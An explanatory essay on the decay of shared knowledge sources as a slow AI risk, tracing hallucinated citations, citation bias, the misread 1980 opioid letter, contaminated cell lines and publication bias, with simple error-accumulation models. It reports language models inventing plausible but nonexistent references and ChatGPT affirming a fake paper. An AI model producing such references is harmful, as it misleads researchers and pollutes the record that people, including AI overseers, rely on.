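# Degradation of shared epistemic infrastructure as a slow-moving AI risk

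## What is shared epistemic infrastructure, and what would its decay mean?

Shared epistemic infrastructure is the set of sources, institutions and tools that a society uses to record, check and find knowledge. It includes scientific papers and the citations that link them, encyclopedias, datasets, archives and search engines. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone has been able to produce fluent, well-formatted text on almost any subject in seconds, and some of that text has ended up in these sources. Researchers, librarians and journal editors now ask whether unreliable material is coming in faster than people can find and remove it. Some writers on AI safety count the possible decay of this infrastructure among the slow-moving risks of AI, which build up through many small events rather than a single disaster.

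A reference in education research shows the problem on a small scale. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, recounts reading a submitted manuscript in December 2025 and finding that it cited a 2021 article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication", under his name. The reference included volume and page numbers and named a journal he had published in, and he works on all the topics in the title. A web search turned up another nonexistent article with the same title, this time dated 2022, in a different journal and with a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, with whom he has written other work.

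In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay investigated what appears to be the same reference and found 43 citations to it in Google Scholar. When Google Scholar cannot match an item in a bibliography to any document, it sometimes creates a bare entry for the missing work, and that entry collects citations as a real paper would. Anyone who searches for the title then finds what looks like confirmation that the paper exists. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate the paper and got the answer that it existed, along with a pointer to a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, depending on how Tay worded the question.

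Nobody has established who or what first made the reference up. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, which would point to human carelessness, but Tay adds that these are very poor sources whose dates may be wrong.

### Relying on other people's checks

The term "epistemic infrastructure" goes back at least to Hedstrom and King's chapter *Epistemic infrastructure in the rise of the knowledge economy* (2006). In the abstract of a talk, King describes such infrastructure as conveying what a society knows and how it came to know it. His examples include libraries, archives, museums, zoos, planetaria and Wikipedia. How a society came to know something matters as much as what it knows, because a reader who can see where a claim came from can test it.

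Scholars of science more often use a related term, "knowledge infrastructures", which Paul Edwards defined in 2010 as "robust networks of people, artifacts, and institutions" that generate, share and maintain knowledge about the world. According to *Sustaining Knowledge Infrastructures* (2025), the definition was first meant for systems such as weather forecasting and labor statistics, and scholars have since extended it to repositories and libraries. *Digital Data Archives as Knowledge Infrastructures* (2018) applies it to data archives, and *SciCom Wiki* (2025) to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the Wikipedia community. Edwards's definition includes people, so on this view Wikipedia is both its articles and the volunteers who write and monitor them, and either can decay.

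Citations, encyclopedias and datasets are all shared epistemic infrastructure because they make it workable for strangers to depend on each other's knowledge. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the philosopher John Hardwig's point that nobody has the time or the means to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony and expertise of others. A reader who accepts a cited claim relies on the author having opened the source and found the claim there. Someone who looks up a date in an encyclopedia relies on editors having compared the article with its references. A researcher who downloads a dataset relies on whoever took the measurements and wrote down how, and on the archive that kept the file intact.

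*Beyond Tools* (2025) gives weather forecasting as an example. Climate scientists, emergency crews and ordinary citizens use the system in different ways, but all can act on a forecast of three inches of snow without owning weather instruments.

Relying on other people's checks saves an enormous amount of labor, but readers can't tell just by looking at a source if the check never happened. Each author who cited Williamson's nonexistent article could assume that the previous one had read it.

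### Pollution and depletion

Such a system can decay through pollution, when bad material comes in, or through depletion, when people stop contributing and checking.

Depletion is the less visible process. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot has no reason to ask the question on a public forum, where others could have found the reply later. If enough people do this, the public stock of answers stops growing and the old ones go out of date, though every entry was correct when it was written. Skills can be depleted too. Marchal and colleagues warn that people who hand their reading and reasoning to AI systems may lose the ability to judge the results.

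Whether AI on balance depletes the public stock of knowledge is an empirical question, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes what would count against the idea. Contributions might not have fallen in fields that use AI heavily, after accounting for activity that has moved elsewhere. People might spend the time AI saves them on more valuable public work. AI systems might add as much to general knowledge as they displace. Or the quality of AI recommendations in fields that use AI heavily might not drop, even over a period long enough for a shrinking public stock to have had an effect.

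An auditor can measure pollution by sampling a source and checking its contents, but would miss depletion, which shows up in counts of edits, questions, reviews and active volunteers. Each process also worsens the other, because bad entries take up checkers' time and more of them get through when checkers leave.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) defines "epistemic pollution" as the contamination of the scientific literature and the systems around it by artifacts that look like legitimate contributions but are unreliable. Those systems include preprint servers, peer-review records, citation networks, rankings of AI systems on standard tests, and the text used to train AI. Ma attributes the problem to the fact that producing a plausible paper now takes less work, while checking one does not. Here the term also covers encyclopedias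 and other reference works, and means the build-up in shared sources of material that looks reliable but is not, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

Ma distinguishes pollution from three older problems. Fraud requires intent to deceive, while pollution also includes negligent and low-effort work. Predatory publishing, in which journals charge authors but do little or no reviewing, happens at the margins of science, while pollution also gets into mainstream journals and conferences. Pollution damages the material that scientists use in their own work, whereas misinformation aimed at the public damages the channels through which people hear about science.

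A case from early 2026 illustrates the boundary with fraud. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, received an alert that a dental journal had cited him. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference placed it in *Nature*, and its DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper) did not lead to his work. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill, for *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (2026), that a language model had suggested the reference, that it was included by mistake during drafting, and that it did not affect the conclusions. If that account is right, there was no fraud, but a respectable journal still carried a reference to a nonexistent paper until it issued a correction in March.

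The categories can overlap. A paper mill, a business that produces and sells fraudulent or worthless research papers, commits fraud and pollutes the literature in the same act. Under either definition, pollution includes careless articles by humans but not accurate articles by AI systems.

### Models, journals and detectors

A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting which words come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a large body of text. The model picks up a great deal of information about the world this way, but unevenly. It tends to learn a fact well if thousands of documents repeat it, and may learn almost nothing about a fact that appears only once or twice. Scholarly references appear millions of times, so the model learns their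 format well. When asked for a source on a narrow topic, it can therefore produce a correctly formatted reference whose details are probable but wrong. The prediction step doesn't check the result against the world. Later stages of training reward good answers, and if the grading gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing scores better on average.

Naddaf and Quill analyze one reference produced this way. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session treatments in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published on such treatments for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, and the page range is plausible. The DOI begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes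 a study of the Williamson reference, which similarly concluded that real authors, journals, dates and keywords are combined in predictable ways.

An *invented reference* is a citation to a work that does not exist, also called a hallucinated, ghost or zombie citation. *Nature*'s news team roughly estimates that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain at least one. *Failed verification*, where the cited source is real but does not contain the claim, is harder to spot. Models that search the web produce fewer invented references than models that rely on their parameters alone. But search does little to prevent failed verification, and it can turn up other people's invented references, as Tay's test with ChatGPT showed.

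Scientific claims usually enter the record through a journal or a conference. Many authors first post a *preprint*, a version of the paper that no journal has reviewed yet, on a public server. In *peer review*, editors send the manuscript to a few experts, who judge whether the work is new, whether it matters, and whether the evidence supports the claims. Ma argues that checking the evidence often takes the most work, because a reviewer has to trace the whole chain of reasoning. Reviewers rarely look up the references; according to Tay, they concentrate on method and argument, and copy editors concentrate on formatting.

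That gap explains how the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* could publish a paper in November 2025 in which five of the 17 references do not seem to exist. Retraction Watch reported the problem in *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article (not) written by our cofounder* (2025). One of the five references credits Ivan Oransky, a founder of Retraction Watch, with a *Nature* article he never wrote. The paper was about the misuse of websites where readers criticize published research, and its last author was the journal's editor-in-chief.

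When someone finds a fault in a published paper, the journal can print a correction, attach an "expression of concern" while it investigates, or issue a *retraction*, which formally withdraws the paper. A retracted paper normally stays online with a notice, so that readers who come across a citation to it can find out what happened.

*AI-text detectors* estimate whether a language model wrote a given text, typically by measuring how predictable its wording is or by comparing it with known samples of human and machine writing. They miss some machine text and flag some human text, and the rarer machine text is, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 articles are AI-written, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 45 articles correctly and 19 wrongly, so about three flags in ten are mistaken. If only 10 of the 1,000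 were AI-written, the same detector would flag 9 correctly and about 20 wrongly. If the error rates are known, researchers can correct for them when estimating how much of a collection is AI-written, but the correction can't show whether a particular author was wrongly flagged.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would identify where a text came from without establishing whether it is true. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. That figure reflects a change in how newsrooms work, but it doesn't measure how often those articles are wrong.

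### The risk hypothesis

The worry about decay is really four claims, and people who discuss it often run them together.

1. **Contamination is growing.** A larger share of what enters shared sources is unreliable than before language models came into wide use. A rising number of discovered errors would not be enough to establish this, since the number also goes up when the literature expands or when people look harder.

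2. **Contamination outpaces repair.** More unreliable material comes in than reviewers, editors, volunteers and software keep out, correct or withdraw, so the amount left standing increases. Depletion bears on this claim directly, because it takes away the people who do the repairing.

3. **The harm is of a distinct kind.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an "epistemic erosion" in which no single use of AI does fundamental damage and the sum of all of them does. If so, the usual categories of AI harm, such as deliberate misuse or the failure of a particular system, would fit it badly. The rival view is that AI has only sped up an old problem. Tay takes roughly this line about invented references, which existed long before language models and spread through weaknesses that were already there.

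4. **The decay weakens oversight of AI.** Oversight means people's ability to know what AI systems do, judge whether it is acceptable, and correct or stop them. Those who exercise it depend on research papers, test results and records of past incidents, which are themselves part of the shared infrastructure.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Contamination could grow without outpacing repair if better screening at journals kept up with the rising inflow. The literature could also get worse every year without its problems being of a new kind. The other three claims do not establish the one about oversight, which also requires that the contamination reach the particular sources that regulators, auditors and safety researchers use, and mislead these people in ways that their other evidence does not correct.

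## How did errors spread through science before AI?

False claims became accepted in science long before language models existed, usually without invented references. Researchers cited the studies that agreed with them and left out the rest, repeated colleagues' summaries without reading the source, or kept using findings after journals had retracted them. If Tay is right that AI has only sped up an old problem, these cases show how long errors could last when people wrote everything, and what it took to remove them.

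### Selective citation in a muscle disease

Sporadic inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease that mostly affects people over 50. By 2007, at least 200 journal articles had stated that patients' muscle fibers produce beta amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibers. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced this claim through 242 papers that discussed it and marked each of the 675 citations between them as supportive, neutral or critical.

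He then compared ten papers that contained primary data, meaning measurements of patients' own muscle. Four papers, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibers. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*. It occurred even within a single laboratory, whose members cited other primary data on the subject 104 times but never cited one of their own critical papers.

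*Amplification* is the spread of a claim through papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. An author cites a review, which cites an earlier review, which cites an experiment, and each link adds apparent support without adding evidence. Greenberg found that between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, and supportive chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553. One new citation to a much-cited review creates many chains at once, so the chain count measures how well connected the claim was, not how many people repeated it. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 chains. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all chains.

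In Greenberg's third mechanism, *invention*, papers present as fact something that nobody has established. Some researchers had suggested that amyloid might appear early in the disease, before other damage, and later papers cited them as having shown it. Nine of the 37 citations given for this claim led to papers that contained nothing about timing, which makes them cases of failed verification. Another form of invention changed the meaning of real data. One laboratory had found no amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 citation chains.

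To find out how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which everyone who made the claim also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers gained the same standing as the supportive ones. The belief also guided treatment trials and helped researchers justify requests for funding. Greenberg obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and found citation bias or invention in eight.

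Greenberg tested whether the evidence justified the confidence placed in the claim, not whether the claim was true, and researchers still disagreed after he published his map. *Inclusion-Body Myositis Associated with Alzheimer's Disease* (Levacic, Peddareddygari and colleagues, 2013) still listed amyloid deposits among the features that the two diseases share. *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* (Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues, 2015) took the opposite view, and its subtitle puts "the inflammatory egg" before "the degenerative chicken". *Integrated Multi-Omics Analysis for Inferring Molecular Players in Inclusion Body Myositis* (2023) treats amyloid in patients' saliva as evidence of degeneration. The oldest papers in Greenberg's network date from 1992, so the question has stayed open for more than three decades.

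### A five-sentence letter about addiction

In January 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients. Among the 11,882 who had received at least one narcotic, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, and they concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. The letter gave no doses, no length of treatment and no follow-up after discharge, so it could not show what would happen to people who took opioids at home for months.

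Many doctors later cited Porter and Jick's 1980 letter on opioid addiction as evidence for more than it could show. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017, each assessed independently by two reviewers. Of these, 439 (72%) used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the patients had been in the hospital. Eleven other letters published in the same journal in the same months had a median of 11 citations. Citations of Porter and Jick rose sharply after 1995, when the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market. One citing author, quoted by CBS News, wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

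Drug companies helped spread the misreading. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* (Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues, 2024) searched documents that opioid companies had disclosed in lawsuits and found 3,666 that cited at least one of 15 scientific articles to support five inaccurate claims. Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, gave its sales force a template for answering doctors who worried about addiction. The template cited Porter and Jick and misstated how long the patients had taken the drugs. Another of the 15 articles used a single case to introduce "pseudoaddiction", the idea that a patient who seems addicted may only need more pain relief. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) found that 224 articles had discussed the concept by 2014 and that none had tested it empirically.

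More than 183,000 Americans died from prescription opioids between 1999 and 2015, and Leung and colleagues believe that the way people cited the letter contributed to the crisis by calming prescribers' fears. *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis* (Becker and Fiellin, 2017) considers it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on medical care, and treats it as typical of how companies and others influenced doctors. The industry documents fit this second view better, since the letter was one of many tools in a large marketing effort and the companies would probably have found another citation without it.

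The misuse lasted about three decades. Until the journal put its full archive online in 2010, anyone who wanted to check the letter needed the printed issue. Approving citations had become much less common by the time Leung and colleagues counted them, but the damage was already clear. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer had pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about addiction. The journal did not attach a warning to the letter until 2017.

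Some of the people who reported the misquotation also got the letter wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter* reports that nearly 40,000 patients received the drugs, but that was the number whose records Porter and Jick had searched. California Healthline's *How One Letter To The Editor Helped Shape The Course* prints the number who received them as 11,822 instead of 11,882. A medical review, *The opioid epidemic*, places the four addictions after the patients left the hospital, a detail that is not in the letter.

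### The missing decimal point

The best-known error about a correction concerns spinach. In the usual version, a chemist in the 1890s misplaced a decimal point and gave spinach ten times its real iron content, and German scientists found the mistake in the 1930s, after the cartoon sailor Popeye had made the vegetable famous. The social anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal came across the story in a 1995 medical article. Lusk's *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?* quotes the passage, which cites a 1981 piece by a writer named Hamblin. Rekdal looked up Hamblin's piece and found that it gave no source for the story. *academic urban legends about spinach and iron* reproduces his complaint that many authors had nevertheless repeated the story in journals and books.

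Mike Sutton, a criminologist, had already looked for the original error so that he could cite it in an article about the effects of bad data on policy. In *Spinach Iron and Popeye*, Sutton (2010) reports that he found no misplaced decimal point in the 1890s and no correction in the 1930s. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a publishing blog that retold both investigations, adds that the names of the German scientists change from one version of the story to the next. Popeye's creator, E. C. Segar, had not promoted spinach for its iron either. In the strip Sutton found, Popeye recommends it for vitamin A.

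Sutton thinks that contamination during the analysis, or confusion between fresh and dried spinach, explains the high early figures. A table in *Dietetic Notes* (1908) shows how the confusion could happen. It lists spinach at 40 milligrams of iron per 100 grams, the highest value of any food in the table, but the figure is for dried material and comes with a note to allow for water. Fresh spinach is about nine-tenths water, so a reader who missed the note would overstate its iron roughly tenfold, even without misplacing a decimal point.

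*The wrong old narrative* reports a real decimal error in a 1939 *Science* article on the iron in dried peas and beans. It suggests that the nutritionist Arnold Bender later misremembered this error as part of the history of spinach and so started the legend in the 1970s. This explanation is plausible, but no document confirms it.

The story of the correction circulated for at least 29 years, from Hamblin to Sutton, and doubts about it began when one author needed a source for a footnote. The harm was slight because spinach is healthy, though someone short of iron would do better with red meat or egg yolks. But a story about other people's carelessness seems to make readers less careful. In another paper, Rekdal traced a much-quoted warning about inaccurate references from Katherine Frost Bruner, a former editorial assistant at the American Psychological Association, and found that most authors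 who quoted it had done so inaccurately.

Unsupported numbers can also spread through citations. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for it. They found the figure in 37 popular media items and in 76 academic articles, which had been cited 4,125 times. Some writers had changed the number or its context, and some cited each other in chains that never reached a source. Circular citation also occurs on Wikipedia, when a journalist copies an unsourced sentence and an editor then cites the journalist's article as its source.

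### Mislabeled cells and withdrawn papers

A careful reader could have caught the errors about opioids and spinach by opening the source. But careful reading doesn't catch mislabeled laboratory cells, because the people who did the experiment usually don't know about the mistake.

A cell line is a population of cells, grown from one tissue sample, that keeps dividing in the laboratory, so researchers can share it for decades. The best-known human line, HeLa, comes from the cervical cancer of Henrietta Lacks, who was treated in Baltimore in 1951. It grows so vigorously that a few stray cells can take over another culture. In 1967 the geneticist Stanley Gartler published evidence that HeLa had replaced 18 supposedly different lines, and Walter Nelson-Rees later found it in more than 40 lines. According to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, their colleagues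 reacted with disbelief and resentment.

Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, estimated how many papers such mistakes had affected. They took 451 registered cell lines with no reported genuine stock and searched for articles that named one of them or cited the paper that introduced it. They found 32,755 articles, which had been cited more than 500,000 times. By their own checks, up to a tenth of the articles may not belong in the count, but the search also missed papers that name their cells only in the main text. The articles make up a little under 0.8% of the literature on cells, and the papers that cite them make up perhaps 10%. The 10% is an upper limit on the spread, because a paper can cite one of these articles without repeating its error.

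More than half of the articles (57%) appeared from 2000 on, decades after the first warnings. This is partly because biology as a whole grew, but researchers also missed specific corrections. For example, a laboratory introduced ALVA-31 in 1993 as a new prostate cancer cell line, but in 2001 it turned out to be identical to an older line called PC-3. Horbach and Halffman found 22 later papers that referred to ALVA-31. Researchers had used the cells in 20 of them, and only two papers mentioned the mistake. One team repeated its ALVA-31 experiments in PC-3 cells to check that the effect was not limited to one cell type, although the two lines were the same.

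That mix-up may have done little damage, since both lines came from prostate cancer and some experiments work with almost any human cell. In other cases, researchers studied the wrong disease. A group of lines they used as thymus cells came from a liver cancer. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* shows that none of six widely used lines for adenoid cystic carcinoma, a rare tumor, came from a patient with that tumor. Three were HeLa, one was a bladder cancer, one came from a mouse and one from a rat.

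Researchers have had a standard DNA test for identifying cell lines since 2001. It has reduced misidentification where someone requires the test, but has not ended it. *Cell line authentication* describes a three-year check of 747 manuscripts before peer review, in which about 65% arrived without valid test documents and 216 of the 4,138 human cell lines (5.2%) were misidentified. Relying on researchers to heed warnings voluntarily works less well. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines*, which covers lines for a cancer of the upper throat, reports a January 2024 search showing that use of the HeLa-contaminated lines was still rising after the contamination was officially announced.

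Researchers can keep citing a paper as sound after its retraction, although retraction ought to work better than a register because the journal itself announces that the paper is unsound. *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report* (Schneider, Ye and colleagues, 2020) examines citations of a 2005 trial of omega-3 fatty acids in patients with chronic lung disease. The journal *Chest* retracted the trial report in 2008 because of falsified data. Of the 112 later citations whose wording the team could examine, 107 (96%) did not mention the retraction, and 44 of those described the trial in detail. Very few of the citations were legitimate, as a citation in a study of fraud would be. Eleven years after the retraction, researchers were still citing the trial to support a nutritional treatment that no high-quality trial had tested for the same effect on inflammation.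 The harm to patients is unknown. Chatbots now also draw on retracted papers.

Some retractions work as intended. Leyvraz, Laillou and colleagues (2016), in *Retraction*, withdrew their own 2015 study of food fortification in Bangladesh because they had misread a standard for rice as milligrams per kilogram instead of milligrams per 100 grams. Unlike the error in the spinach legend, this tenfold nutrition error was real, and they corrected and republished the paper within about a year.

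### Copied misprints

In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury used misprints in citations to try to measure whether scientists read the papers they cite. Of about 4,300 citations to a famous 1973 physics paper, 196 contained misprints, such as a wrong page or volume number. There were only 45 different misprints, and one of them appeared 78 times. 78 people are very unlikely to have independently mistyped a page number in the same way, so most of them must have copied the reference from someone else's list.

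If someone working from the original paper made each of the 45 distinct misprints once, and the other 151 are copies, then the share of citing authors who went to the original is 45/196, or 23%. People who copy a reference also make new misprints, so the true share should be somewhat lower, and Simkin and Roychowdhury settled on about 20%.

The estimate depends on strong assumptions. One is that an author who copies a reference has not read the paper, though many people read a paper and then copy the reference from elsewhere. Another is that the 5% of citations with misprints are typical of the rest. Some misprints are also easier to make than others, so a few of the repeats may be independent mistakes, which would make copying look more common than it was. The 20% figure is therefore better evidence of how many authors took the reference from the paper itself than of how many read it.

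Direct checks also turn up many errors. Malcolm Wright and J. Scott Armstrong collected such studies in 2008, and a reader's comment under The Scholarly Kitchen's article gives some of the results. Rates of incorrect references ranged from 31% in public health journals to 67% in obstetrics and gynecology. A 2003 survey of medical journals found a 20% rate of errors in reporting what a source contained. Misreporting a source matters much more than getting a page number wrong, which wastes a few minutes of a reader's time but doesn't affect the science.

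### How a community can come to believe a false claim

The critical papers in Greenberg's network were published, but many negative results, in which a test fails to support a claim, never are. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* cites a 1959 count of four journals in which 97% of the articles that used significance tests favored their hypothesis. In a similar 2010 analysis, the share in psychology and psychiatry was still over 92%. A literature has *publication bias* when a study's result affects its chance of being published.

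Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, built a mathematical model of how publication bias affects belief. In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly. Each test comes out positive with probability α if the claim is false, and negative with probability β if it is true. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction ρ of the negative ones. Readers see only the published results and update their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, as though those were all the results.

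The process is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each published result changes the odds by a fixed factor:

- a positive result multiplies them by (1 − β)/α;
- a negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α).

When belief in a claim rises above an upper threshold, the community treats the claim as fact and stops testing it, which Nissen and colleagues call canonization. When belief falls below a lower threshold, the community drops the claim.

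In one setting they examined, α, the rate of false positives, is 5%, and β, the rate of false negatives, is 40%. Readers start out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false, and the thresholds are 99.9% and 0.1%. A positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.05 = 12, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.4/0.95 ≈ 0.421. It takes almost three negative results to cancel one positive, because readers expect tests to miss true effects fairly often but rarely to find false ones.

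If the claim is false, 1,000 tests produce about 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If journals publish all the positives but only a tenth of the negatives, readers see 50 positives and 95 negatives, or roughly one positive for every two negatives. After ten positive and twenty negative publications, the odds in favor of the claim are 12¹⁰ × 0.421²⁰, or about 1,900 to 1. That exceeds the 99.9% threshold (999 to 1), so the community accepts a false claim even though two thirds of the published results went against it. If journals had published everything, the first eight results would all have been negative about two times in three, which would have been enough to reject the claim.

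With these error rates and thresholds, Nissen and colleagues calculate that a false claim is likely to become accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Real fields can fall below that. They cite earlier work on a set of antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies were published as negative. Another five negative studies were published in a form that made them look positive.

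Demanding more evidence does not help when published results push belief in the wrong direction on average, because a higher threshold gives them more time to do so. With a false positive rate of 25%, and fewer than about 30% of negative results in print, stricter standards made false claims more likely to be accepted. *P-hacking*, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, also makes things worse, because it raises the real false positive rate above the one readers assume. If the real rate is 25% and readers assume 5%, false claims can become accepted as fact even when journals publish every negative result.

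Reassuringly, true claims almost always win acceptance in the model, so publication bias adds false claims to the accepted facts but seldom keeps true ones out. Negative results also become more surprising, and so easier to publish, as a claim gains acceptance. When Nissen and colleagues included this effect, the model community accepted far fewer false claims in many settings. Something like this seems to have happened in evolutionary biology, where the first papers on a link between bodily symmetry and mating success all reported strong effects, and papers that found no link appeared later.

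The model assumes that readers know each test's nominal error rates and weigh every result exactly, yet never suspect that studies are missing. Real scientists do the arithmetic less well but often know about a colleague's failed experiment. The model also assumes that readers see every published result, which is too optimistic for the network Greenberg studied. A supportive paper there received about 25 times as many citations as a critical one, so a reader who found papers by following citations would rarely have seen the critical evidence. Citation bias could therefore do the same damage as publication bias, even in a field whose journals published everything.

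### How well did science correct itself?

Whether these cases show that science is resilient depends on what one expects of it. Someone found each of these errors and published the finding. Any competent researcher can use the methods that exposed them, such as tracing a citation to its source or testing a cell's DNA. Many published errors also do little harm. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* points out that an invalid finding hardly matters if everyone ignores it, and that the damage comes when a field adopts it, as medicine did with the belief that stress plays a large part in causing ulcers.

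But science was much worse at removing errors than at finding them. Biologists kept using ALVA-31 for 15 years after its exposure, and researchers kept citing the omega-3 trial approvingly after its retraction. A correction appears in one place, while the claim remains in hundreds of papers whose authors have no duty to change them. Finding the errors also took a lot of work, and few claims ever get that much attention. Greenberg searched 766 papers for statements about a single claim, and Leung and colleagues had two people assess each of 608 citations of a five-sentence letter.

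The known cases also can't show how long a typical error lasts. They are famous partly because they lasted, and few people write about mistakes that researchers fix within a year, as Leyvraz and colleagues fixed theirs. This makes science look worse than it was, but undiscovered errors have the opposite effect because they aren't counted, and they may still be doing harm.

Systematic checks avoid part of this problem. The screening of 747 manuscripts covered cell lines that nobody had suspected, so it produced a rate (5.2%) rather than a list of known cases. It worked because a DNA profile can identify a cell line, but most scientific claims have no comparable test. Nobody knows what share of its errors science caught before 2022, so there is no firm baseline for judging whether AI has raised or lowered that share.

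## Why might AI let errors build up faster than they are corrected?

There is no baseline from before 2022, so the case that AI has made things worse rests partly on an argument about effort. Ma points out that a plausible paper used to take expertise, data, analysis and a lot of time, and few people would put that much work into something they did not take seriously. That effort acted as a rough, unintended filter. Language models have removed much of the effort of writing a plausible paper, but much less of the effort of checking one.

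### Cheap to write, costly to check

To check a paper, a reader has to identify the main claims, find the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions, and decide whether the evidence is good enough. Everyone who wants to rely on the paper has to repeat this work. Suppose a paper takes 400 hours to produce and ten hours to check. If AI cuts the production time to ten hours and checking still takes ten, one careful reader spends as long on the paper as its author did, and ten readers together spend ten times as long.

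Ma derives from this that science can keep up only while the time it takes to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the total time people have for checking. Reviewers can therefore fall behind even if they are as careful as ever.

Ma doubts that better AI models will solve the problem by making fewer mistakes and catching more of other people's. First, people who profit from worthless papers don't need the most reliable model, because a paper mill's customers will pay for anything that gets past an editor. Second, a better writing model lets one person produce many more papers at almost no extra cost, while a better checking model still has to work through each paper separately, and a complex argument is hard to divide among several checkers.

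Ma's point about incentives seems stronger than the one about scale. Checking software can also run on thousands of papers at once, and a journal could reject whatever fails. Ma cites tests from 2025, in which models did poorly at finding significant errors in manuscripts, to show that automated checking is weak. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those tests are poor evidence about current models. But some errors leave no trace in the text. A model can notice that an average in a clinical trial report is impossible, but it can't tell from the report whether the patients existed. Someone has to ask for the records or repeat the work to find that out.

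Formal mathematics is an exception. When authors write a proof in the language Lean, a program checks every step, so readers don't have to. Most fields have nothing comparable, which is partly why Ma wants authors to publish a map of their argument with the paper.

### When errors level off and when they don't

A simple model shows how much depends on the way an institution makes corrections. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Journals publish N papers a year, and a share p of them is unsound. Each year, people correct a share c of all the unsound papers still standing. If E unsound papers are standing this year, next year's number is

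E + pN − cE

If journals publish N papers a year, a share p of them are unsound, and a share c of the uncorrected unsound papers are corrected each year, then the number of uncorrected unsound papers, E, stops changing when corrections equal new errors, at E = pN/c. With N = 100,000, p = 2% and c = 10%, journals add 2,000 unsound papers a year and the total levels off at 20,000. If AI raises output to 150,000 papers and the unsound share to 4%, while c stays at 10%, journals add 6,000 a year and the total levels off at 60,000.

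The total always levels off in this version because more errors lead to more corrections. If people can instead correct only 2,000 papers a year, however many are unsound, they just keep up at the old rate. At the new rate they fall behind by 4,000 papers every year, and the total grows without limit.

| Years after the increase | Standing errors if people correct 10% of them a year | Standing errors if people correct 2,000 papers a year |
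|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| 5 | 36,400 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 46,100 | 60,000 |
| 20 | 55,100 | 100,000 |

The totals are almost the same for the first few years, so a short run of data would not be enough to tell which version describes a real institution.

A backlog that grows without limit would also harm most readers less than it suggests, because the literature grows too. With fixed correction capacity, the unsound share of all papers approaches 4,000 in every 150,000, or about 2.7%. An editor who has to clear the backlog faces an ever longer list, but the chance that a randomly chosen paper is unsound never exceeds 4%. For someone who picks papers at random, the most important number is p, the share of new papers that are unsound.

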